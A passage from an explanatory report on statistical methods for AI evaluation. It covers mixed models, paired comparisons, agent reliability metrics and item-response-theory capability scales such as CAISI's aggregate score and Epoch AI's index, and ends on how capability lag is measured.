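All three methods gave similar accuracy scores, so evaluators would choose between them mainly for the intervals they produce. The choice between measuring benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy matters more. NIST points out that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. One may be clearly better at GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions without clear evidence that it is better at similar questions in general.

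The GLMM also shows what kind of questions a benchmark contains. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than the physics or biology ones. The question writers' difficulty labels did little to predict which questions were hard for the models. This may be because different questions are hard for people and models, or because the labels are poor.

The most useful result for planning a test comes from two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Models answer word problems about small tables in "Penguins in a Table" and decide whether an argument is logically valid in "Formal Fallacies". On Penguins, the models answered the same question more consistently than on Formal Fallacies, but their results varied more from question to question. By Miller's formula, repeated attempts would help more on Formal Fallacies, while Penguins needs more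 questions.

### When the assumptions fail

A GLMM gives narrower intervals because it makes extra assumptions, and NIST claims this advantage only when the GLMM is well specified. The simple equation assumes that if a question is harder for one AI model, it is harder for all of them by the same amount in log-odds, and that the bell curve describes the difficulties well. Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, and that a failed check can reveal a problem with the benchmark.

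Both GLMMs and simple averages require a sensible definition of the wider set of tasks that a benchmark represents. No benchmark is a random sample of all mathematics. For OTIS-AIME 2025, the wider set is something like other problems for the same practice exam, so even a correct interval for generalised accuracy is little evidence of how well a model handles geometry proofs or company accounts.

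Questions may also come in groups. A reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled. SWE-Bench Verified is similar, because its problems come from only 12 repositories. A model that is unusually good at Django gains on many problems at once, so CAISI's error of 1.8 points for GPT-5.5 probably understates the uncertainty about software repair in general. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a mixed model can handle groups with another random effect, but a simple version assumes that questions are equally alike in every group.

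These omissions seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

For agents, the scaffold is another source of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted mixed models to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. The equation has terms for the AI model, the task, the scaffold and each pair of these, since a scaffold may suit one model better than another. The paper then calculated the reliability of the rankings, where 1 means no noise. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models regardless of scaffold.

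Adding tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scaffold. Suppose the variance between models' true abilities is 1 and the variance from how well a model suits a scaffold is 0.5. With one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks there are. With two, the limit is 0.8. In the researchers' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. CAISI uses one scaffold on each agent benchmark, and its standard errors don't account for how scores would change with a different one.

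Standard errors also don't cover mistakes that shift every answer in the same direction. For example, leaving out Z.ai's prompt lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by much more than 0.8 points, its standard error on OTIS-AIME 2025.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Some of this uncertainty disappears when evaluators compare two models on the same test. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out in the difference. They can use this by comparing the models task by task, which is called a *paired comparison*.

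Suppose two models each try the same 100 tasks once:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 65 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 15 |

Model A scores 80% and model B 70%. An evaluator who knows only these averages has to treat the errors in the two scores as independent. The standard errors of 4.0 and 4.6 points then give a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.1 points for the difference. The 95% interval for A's ten-point lead is therefore −2 to 22 points, so B could be the better model.

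In a paired comparison, the 80 tasks on which the models had the same result count as zero. Each of the other 20 counts as +1 or −1. The average difference is still ten points, but its standard error is 4.4, and the interval is about 1 to 19. The same answers now show that A is probably better at tasks of this kind.

Pairing helps whenever the models tend to do poorly on the same tasks. Miller calls the gain free because the evaluator has already collected the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions work by Wang that found paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

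Pairing doesn't always show which model is better, though. GPT-5.5's five-point lead over Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond has an unpaired standard error of nearly four points. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, a plausible but invented figure, pairing would cut the error to about 2.8 points, and the confidence interval would still just include zero. Outsiders can't calculate the real figure because CAISI's report gives only averages. CAISI could publish a list of which tasks each model passed without revealing the tasks.

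### Check what the error bars show

In the GLM-5.2 report, the benchmark charts use standard errors for their error bars, while the charts of combined capability over time use 95% confidence intervals. The results table doesn't define its ± signs, but the numbers match standard errors. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 uses 95% confidence intervals for ExploitBench, where the GLM-5.2 report uses standard errors, so a Kimi K3 bar is about twice as long as a GLM-5.2 bar for an equally precise score. CAISI's results table for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives benchmark scores without any uncertainty.

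Readers who compare scores by checking whether the error bars overlap can see a clear difference where there isn't one, or miss a real one. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 ± 2.0. The unpaired 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead is about −1 to 9 points, which includes zero even though the bars don't overlap.

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.9. If CAISI had drawn 95% intervals, they would have overlapped, because Opus 4.8's would start at 42.5 and GLM-5.2's would end at 45.0. But the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 17 points, so Opus 4.8's lead is probably real. An interval for the difference, preferably a paired one, is therefore a better test than checking whether the bars overlap.

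### The same average, different behaviour

Even a very precise average can leave out what a user most needs to know, such as how reliable an agent is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to measure this reliability, which the Princeton commenters asked NIST to include.

*Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs at a task scores 1 on that task, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Two agents can therefore both succeed in 60% of their runs and get different scores. An agent that always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

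If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to be right every time, while an attacker who can keep trying might need only one success.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA (165 tasks for a general assistant) and the corrected subset of τ-bench (26 tasks), with five runs per task. Besides consistency, they measured *robustness* (for example, how much accuracy falls when someone rewords the instructions) and *predictability* (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). The overall reliability score is the average of these three. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

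Reliability again lagged behind accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool returning an error, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more.

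Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it failed so consistently across repeated runs. The tracker also explains that the formula in the paper's first version was corrected because it gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, which made agents look much less consistent than they were.

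The corrected measure of outcome consistency still depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 80% accuracy can't score below 0.36, while one with 50% can score zero, so the measure is best for comparing agents of similar accuracy. Five runs are also a small sample. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average rather than zero, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

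If models improved until they were always right, they would also be perfectly consistent, and there would be no need to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks. Both points apply to CAISI's suite. A model that scores 97% on a mathematics contest must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.88, so measuring it adds little. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39%, the model's consistency could be almost anything. CAISI's standard errors suggest that it ran the contests four to seven times but tried each CTF-Archive-Diamond challenge only once, probably because agent runs cost much more. CAISI therefore has the least information about consistency on the kind of task where consistency varies most.

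## How are results from different domains combined into one scale?

In May 2026, CAISI summarized each model's results in a single number. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. CAISI calculates this *aggregate capability score* with a method based on *item response theory* (IRT), which educational testers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale.

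### Why not average the percentages?

A simple average wrongly ranks GPT-5.4 mini (72.8%) above V4 Pro (72.1%). In CAISI's rounded figures, V4 Pro matched or beat GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks with scores for both models. GPT-5.4 mini's average is higher because CAISI has no score for it on ARC-AGI-2, a hard benchmark where V4 Pro scored only 46%.

When comparing two models, CAISI could leave out ARC-AGI-2. Leaving out tests doesn't work for the 35 models in its analysis, because older and newer models took different ones. Opus 4 scored 90% on MMLU-Pro in 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond in 2026. The second score was lower because the test was much harder, not because Anthropic's models had got worse.

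*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compared simple averages with item response theory (IRT) on the same simulated results. The averages became less accurate as more results were missing and the tests differed more in difficulty. But the paper acknowledges that generating the results from an IRT equation favours IRT. The comparison therefore shows that IRT works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real benchmarks.

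### The equation

CAISI's equation is easiest to understand through *odds*, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, and a 50% chance means odds of 1.

Suppose that every AI model has a strength, every task has a hardness, and the odds of success are the strength divided by the hardness. A model with strength 6 then has odds of 3 on a task with hardness 2, or a 75% chance of solving it. Doubling the model's strength doubles its odds on every task. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

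log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = θ − δ

Solving for *p* gives the form that CAISI uses:

*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

- *p* is the chance that a particular AI model solves a particular task.
- θ (theta) is the AI model's ability, the logarithm of its strength.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, the logarithm of its hardness.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1.
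- e is the constant 2.718…, the base of the logarithms.

This is the simplest equation in NIST AI 800-3, with θ and δ in place of *a* and *d*. Statisticians call it the Rasch model, or the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model because difficulty is the only number that describes each task.

The equation lets evaluators compare models that took different tests. If two models try the same task, the difference in their log-odds is (θ₁ − δ) − (θ₂ − δ) = θ₁ − θ₂, which doesn't depend on the task's difficulty. *Models*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, explains that evaluators can therefore estimate a model's ability from any set of tasks whose difficulty they know, if the equation fits the data.

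### Fitting three models and four tasks

Suppose three models each try four tasks once. The table shows the results, with the chance of success that the fitted equation gives in brackets:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | solved (90%) | solved (90%) | solved (60%) | failed (60%) | 3 |
| Model B | solved (71%) | failed (71%) | failed (29%) | solved (29%) | 2 |
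| Model C | failed (40%) | solved (40%) | failed (10%) | failed (10%) | 1 |

A computer finds these chances by adjusting the three abilities and four difficulties until the observed results are as likely as possible. The best-fitting abilities are 1.29 for A, 0 for B and −1.29 for C. The best-fitting difficulties are −0.87 for tasks 1 and 2, which two models solved, and 0.87 for tasks 3 and 4, which only one model solved. With these values, each row's chances add up to the number of tasks the model solved (for A, 90% + 90% + 60% + 60% = 3), and each column's chances add up to the number of models that solved the task.

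Only the differences between these numbers matter. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the chances unchanged, so the evaluator has to choose where to put zero.

The fit ranks the models only by how many tasks they solved, so B gets no extra credit for solving task 4, which A failed. When every model takes the same tasks and all tasks count equally, this kind of IRT therefore gives the same ranking as an ordinary average.

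The two methods differ when results are missing. Suppose model D tries only tasks 3 and 4, model E tries only tasks 1 and 2, and each solves one of its two. Both score 50%. If the task difficulties stay the same, D's ability is 0.87 and E's is −0.87, because D did as well on harder tasks.

The method also can't produce a finite difficulty estimate for a task that every model solves. If all three models had solved task 1, lowering its estimated difficulty would always improve the fit, so the estimate would keep falling without limit. Analysts can drop such tasks or add an assumption that keeps the estimates within a sensible range.

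### What 460 points mean

CAISI reports ability on a scale where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds. Multiplying θ by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to points. This puts model A about 224 points above model B, and model D about 304 points above model E.

The number 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. Elo's equation for the probability that one player beats another has the same form as CAISI's equation for the probability that an AI model solves a task. But chess organisers adjust a player's rating after each game, while CAISI fits its scale to all the results at once.

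GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. The odds ratio is 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, so GPT-5.5's odds should be about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve the task about 14/15 of the time, or 93%. If only one of the two models solves a task, it should be GPT-5.5 about 14 times out of 15.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is much less certain, with an interval of about −3 to 105 points, so the two may be equally capable.

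Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5.5's score of 1260 doesn't mean it is 58% more capable than a model that scores 800. Stanford AIMS Lab compares such scales to the Celsius scale, where differences are meaningful but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

### Why do the benchmark averages look closer?

If each domain counts equally, GPT-5.5 averages 83% on the nine benchmarks in the May report and V4 Pro averages 63%. A 20-point lead seems much smaller than 14 times the odds. But the same odds ratio produces very different gaps in percentage points, depending on how hard the task is:

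| V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5% | 11.5 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 |

The gap between the models' chances of solving a task is largest, at 58 percentage points, when V4 Pro's chance is 21% and GPT-5.5's is 79%. Real benchmarks also include many tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail. If a third of the tasks are like those in the first row, a third like those in the middle row and a third like those in the last, V4 Pro averages 50% and GPT-5.5 about 69%, so a 460-point gap on the scale becomes a gap of about 19 percentage points on the benchmark.

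The effect is strongest near the maximum score. On a test whose tasks are all equally hard, going from 50% to 54% adds 28 points on CAISI's scale, while going from 95% to 99% adds 287. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 19 models scored between 95% and 100% on one safety benchmark, but their fitted abilities varied widely. In that paper's version of IRT, a model's fitted ability also depends on which questions it got right, so the method can separate models with the same total.

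However, the scale magnifies chance differences along with real ones. If a 30-problem test were used alone, solving 29 problems instead of 28 would raise a model's score by about 126 points. CAISI limits this effect by combining many benchmarks.

### How much does each task count?

CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five domains in its May analysis, and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. With only the nine benchmarks in its results table, the weights would be:

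| Benchmark | Share of the total | Tasks | Share per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 285 | 0.07% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 489 | 0.02% |
| PortBench | 10% | not published | – |
| FrontierScience | 10% | 100 | 0.10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 198 | 0.05% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 120 | 0.17% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 30 | 0.22% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 55 | 0.12% |
| SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 58 | 0.11% |

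One OTIS-AIME problem counts about three times as much as one CTF-Archive-Diamond challenge, and 11 times as much as one SWE-Bench Verified repair. OTIS-AIME problems count more because the benchmark divides its share among far fewer tasks, not because they are more important.

Counting every task equally would be worse than weighting domains equally. SWE-Bench Verified would make up 37% of the total (excluding PortBench) simply because it has the most tasks. MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, has a similar imbalance. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 77.55% of MMLU's questions are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so its overall average mostly reflects other subjects. Equal domain weights also stop three similar mathematics contests from counting three times.

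The actual weights in May were different because CAISI fitted the scores to 16 benchmarks, seven of which its report doesn't list. If those included Cybench and CVE-Bench, as in July, each cyber benchmark's weight would be 6.7% or less. One OTIS-AIME problem would then outweigh one CTF-Archive-Diamond challenge by more than nine to one, unless CAISI had also added older mathematics benchmarks. CAISI also doesn't say what happens to a benchmark's weight when a model hasn't been tested on it.

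If CAISI applies the weights in the usual way, models that took the same tests are ranked by their weighted averages. The averages for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro are 83%, 71% and 63%, and their aggregate scores follow the same order. Evaluators who use IRT still have to decide how much each domain matters.

Of the 20 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, cybersecurity contributes 7.8, abstract reasoning 6.6, software engineering 4.1, science 1.1 and mathematics 0.4. More than 70% of the gap comes from two domains with one benchmark each in the table. Different domain weights could change the size of the gap but could not put V4 Pro ahead, because GPT-5.5 scored at least as high on every benchmark. Even V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 would change places only if science and mathematics together made up about 90% of the weight.

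### Linking old models to new ones

Older benchmarks let CAISI put models on one scale even if those models were never run on the same test. Suppose an old model scores 20% on an old test. A later model scores 80% on that test and 20% on a new, harder one, and a third model scores 80% on the new test. If all tasks within a test are equally hard, the second model's odds of solving a task are 16 times the first's, and the third's are 16 times the second's. The third model's odds are therefore 256 times the first's, a difference of 963 points on the scale.

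An error in the middle of the chain carries through to every later model. If the second model had seen some of the old test's tasks and should have scored 60% instead of 80%, the third model's odds would be 96 times those of the first, not 256, which would lower its score by 170 points. Random errors also accumulate along the chain. If each link has a standard error of 40 points, the standard error of the whole chain is about 57.

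For this reason, CAISI keeps old results from benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and Cybench in the fit. GPQA-Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified and two of the mathematics contests provide further links because CAISI used them in both 2025 and 2026. But the newest models score so high on the two contests that those links are little help in measuring how far these models have advanced.

A related risk is that a task's estimated difficulty depends too much on one unusual model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tested this on 15 benchmarks by fitting IRT to 12 models, then refitting it with each model removed in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. This is reassuring, but removing one of 12 models is a milder test than linking two generations through the few models that were run on both sets of tests.

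Stanford AIMS Lab warns that when results are missing systematically from a table, the analysis has to account for why. The gaps in CAISI's results are probably less harmful than those in tables built from developers' announcements, because CAISI runs the tests itself and a company can't hide a bad result by not reporting it.

### How CAISI filled in DeepSeek's cyber score

CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate its 32% score on the full set.

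Suppose CAISI ran 100 challenges, 60 fairly easy and 40 hard, and the model solved 36 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, or 40% in all. If the full benchmark has 95 easy challenges and 190 hard ones, the best estimate is that the model would solve 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which is 76 of 285, or 27%. IRT makes the same kind of correction for each challenge, using difficulties estimated from other models' results.

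Reporting the predicted 32% is better than reporting 40% from an easier subset. But the prediction depends on which results CAISI used to estimate V4 Pro's ability. If CAISI used results from all five domains rather than only cyber, the model's strong mathematics results would have raised its predicted cyber score. CAISI doesn't say which results it used, how many challenges it ran or how uncertain the 32% is.

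CAISI needs only the results of the challenges it ran to compute the aggregate score. Feeding the predicted results back into the fit as if they were V4 Pro's measured results would make the score look more certain than it is.

### Why Kimi K3's interval was so wide

CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity. Kimi K3's position on that scale depended only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI explain that the other models' scores came from more tasks, which covered more kinds of cyber skill.

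For pass-or-fail tasks of known difficulty, the standard error of θ is:

standard error = 1 / √[sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks]

A task adds most to the sum when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. With 41 such tasks, the 95% interval is about ±106 points. With 326, the number of tasks in ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond combined, it is about ±38 points. A task that the model solves 97% of the time adds about one-ninth as much as a 50% task, so saturated tests do little to narrow the interval.

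The formula accounts only for luck on the tasks, not for the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploiting browsers compared with other cyber work. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview ranked in opposite orders on the two cyber benchmarks, so a score based on ExploitBench alone could be misleading even if it were very precise.

### Is there really one ability?

The equation assumes that a model with higher ability is more likely to succeed at every task. A more capable model can still do worse on a test by luck, but it shouldn't do worse across a whole domain.

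The equation doesn't fit V4 Pro's small lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics well. Opus 4.6's aggregate score is 199 points higher, so the equation gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving each task. V4 Pro scored 97% on OTIS-AIME 2025, so Opus 4.6 should have scored higher, but it scored 92%. Chance may explain part of this, but the two models probably also have different strengths.

There is some evidence that a single ability explains much of models' performance across domains. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyzed 36 models' results on Humanity's Last Exam and found that a question's field explained only about 4% of the variation (R² = 0.043). It also estimated ability separately in each field with enough data, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 with the overall ranking. But the questions were all multiple-choice,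 while CAISI's suite combines exam questions with agent tasks, which are more likely to require different abilities.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied IRT to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. It found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. These factors concern behaviour rather than capability, but they show that benchmarks with the same label can measure several things.

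CAISI's results also suggest that performance depends on more than one ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but similar to the older GPT-5.2 overall. A *capability profile*, which reports the results for each domain separately, shows such differences.

### Do all tasks separate models equally well?

The 1PL equation also assumes that a given difference in ability changes the odds by the same factor on every task. On a well-made task, stronger models may succeed far more often than weaker ones. On a task with an unclear description, success may depend mostly on luck. The *two-parameter* version of IRT allows for this by giving each task a slope, *a*:

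*p* = σ(*a*(θ − δ))

A difference of 2 in ability multiplies the odds by 7.4 if *a* is 1, but by only 1.5 if *a* is 0.2. CAISI's statement that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds would then be true on average, at best.

Slopes do seem to vary a lot. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found that on some safety benchmarks a few questions carried most of the information about differences between models. But CAISI's May table has more than 1,300 tasks, not counting PortBench, and results from at most 35 models for each. Slopes estimated from so little data would be very noisy.

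Statisticians also disagree about what an ability scale should be. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, one school prefers the 1PL version because it is the only one of these that gives every task the same unit of ability. This school removes tasks that don't fit the model. Others would rather describe the data as they are, and object that removing tasks throws away information. CAISI says it chose 1PL for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. The simplicity is obvious from the equation, but CAISI has published no figures to support the claim about predictive performance.

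AI evaluators can test the assumption more directly than schools can, because a model can try the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts. If repeated tests show that the same ability gap affects success rates much more on one task than on another of similar difficulty, the slopes differ.

Tasks that don't fit can also be worth investigating. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for questions on which generally stronger models did no better than weaker ones. On the benchmark where this worked best, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. CAISI could use the same method to look for unfair repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified.

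The 1PL equation also fits multiple-choice questions poorly, because it makes a very weak model's chance of answering correctly approach zero, while guessing alone gets about 25% on GPQA-Diamond. A *three-parameter* version adds a minimum chance to account for guessing. The correction can be large for weak models but matters much less for the leading ones. A model that scores 40% on four-option questions would score 20% after correcting for blind guessing, a difference of 170 points on CAISI's scale if all the questions are equally hard.

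### What happens to partial credit?

The equation describes tasks that a model either solves or fails. PortBench gives a percentage of hidden tests passed, and ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per task. CAISI doesn't explain how it puts these results into the fit, and there are several ways to do it:

- It could set a pass mark. With a pass mark of 50%, a program that passes 49% of its tests would count as a failure and one that passes 51% as a success.
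- It could enter the fraction itself, so that a score of 44% counts as 0.44 of a success. This keeps more information, but the usual formula for the error no longer applies.
- It could treat each flag or hidden test as a separate task. But a model that can't trigger a flaw can't earn the later flags either, so the flags aren't independent.

The third option would make the scores look much too precise. ExploitBench has 41 tasks but 656 flags. If the flags on each task always rose and fell together, treating them as independent would make the confidence interval only a quarter as wide as it should be. The wide interval for Kimi K3 suggests that the testers avoided this mistake.

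*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version of IRT for fractional results. The method can estimate a single ability for each test-taker from pass-or-fail answers, probabilities or both. The researchers tested whether it could recover known abilities in simulations. A similar approach could let CAISI combine PortBench's percentages with pass-or-fail results.

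### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and links them through models tested on more than one.

The main difference is that the ECI analyses each model's overall score on a benchmark, while CAISI analyses individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as:

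expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI can give each benchmark its own slope because it needs only 41 of them. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the ECI should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Its odds roughly double on WeirdML and rise eightfold on ARC-AGI, so how much a one-point gain on the ECI changes the odds depends on the benchmark.

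The ECI also handles partial credit more naturally. It treats each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, with random variation that shrinks as the score nears 0 or 1. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*.

| | CAISI's aggregate score | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Results on individual tasks | Overall score on each benchmark |
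| Benchmarks | 16 in May 2026, 15 in July | 41 |
| Slope | Same for every task | One for each benchmark |
| Weights | Equal by domain, then by benchmark (May) | No domain weights, but less noisy benchmarks count for more |
| Scale | 400 points mean ten times the odds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 |
| Reported interval | 95% | 90% |

The ECI covers a wider range of work, but its tests are less controlled. CAISI holds the scaffold and token budget constant on each agent benchmark, whereas many of the ECI's scores come from outside leaderboards or from developers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, reports that the ECI also takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. The ECI is therefore closer to measuring the best result anyone has obtained, and a model that many people have tested has more chances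 to do well.

To avoid unreliable estimates, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. CAISI's tables show why such a rule is useful. GPT-5.5 scored above 90% on all three mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond, so those four scores mostly show that the benchmarks are too easy for the model.

### More than one number

*Multidimensional IRT* gives each model several abilities. With two, the equation might be:

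*p* = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)

Here θ₁ could be skill at exam questions and θ₂ skill at agent work. *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how much a task depends on each skill, and *d* reflects its difficulty. A contest problem might have *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0, while a software repair might depend on both. V4 Pro could then be ahead of Opus 4.6 on θ₁ and behind on θ₂, and the equation would no longer predict that Opus 4.6 does better on every task.

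*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, extends the ECI in this way and adds scores for humans. It argues that no single order of difficulty can be right for both people and AI models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that scores vary along more than one dimension even among AI models.

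One drawback is that there may be no overall winner. If one model leads on two of the four abilities and another leads on the other two, someone has to decide how much each ability matters. Measuring more abilities also requires more data. It can be unclear what each ability represents, because the computer finds patterns in the results and people have to name them.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that all of these scales measure a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which people design in response to the models they already have. When models master one kind of task, evaluators look for another kind that models still fail. A 400-point rise in 2024 and another in 2026 may therefore represent progress on different kinds of task. The equation would treat the two rises as equal, but nothing outside the benchmarks confirms that they are.

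Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calls the work only an early attempt at combining benchmarks. To make scores on its index, the ECI, easier to interpret, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert them back into expected scores on each benchmark. CAISI could do the same for its scores of 800 and 1260.

### The missing method paper

In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". As of early December, NIST's list of CAISI publications didn't include one. The closest publication is NIST AI 800-3, which uses a related equation but doesn't explain how CAISI calculates the aggregate score.

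The July report on GLM-5.2 has a one-page appendix on the method. It repeats the equation and adds an explanation of the trend lines in the charts, but it leaves out the sentence about equal weights. The report shows the aggregate scores only in charts, so readers can't compare exact values with those from May.

For an outside statistician to reproduce the scores, CAISI would have to publish the weights for all the benchmarks in each fit, how it treats partial credit and missing results, and how it sets zero and calculates the intervals. If it also published a list of the tasks each model passed, which paired comparisons need too, readers could check the claim about GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro by counting the tasks that only one of them solved. Both scored 96.4% on PUMaC 2024, so any tasks that only one of them solved must have split evenly between them, rather than 14 to 1. The list would show how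 common such exceptions are.

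## What does it mean to be eight months behind, and is the figure sound?

When CAISI reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, it meant the model's aggregate score was similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. This is a *capability lag*, the time between a model's release and that of an earlier model with a similar score. It describes the past, so it doesn't mean DeepSeek needed eight more months to catch up. The figure is within the range other analysts have found, but it is uncertain because other reasonable tests and matching rules give anything from four to ten months, and CAISI hasn't published the scores readers would need to check the match with GPT-5.

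### From a score to a date

The July report on GLM-5.2 explains the method more fully than the May one. CAISI counts a model as a *frontier model* if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. If a country's developers release models that score 500, 620, 590 and 700, in that order, the third isn't a frontier model. CAISI then fits a straight line to each country's frontier scores by least squares, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

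The fit starts with OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, because frontier models began to support reasoning then. A single line through the periods before and after would be too shallow for recent models and would exaggerate the lag. According to Epoch AI, after the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier rose by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of eight points is about seven months of progress at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

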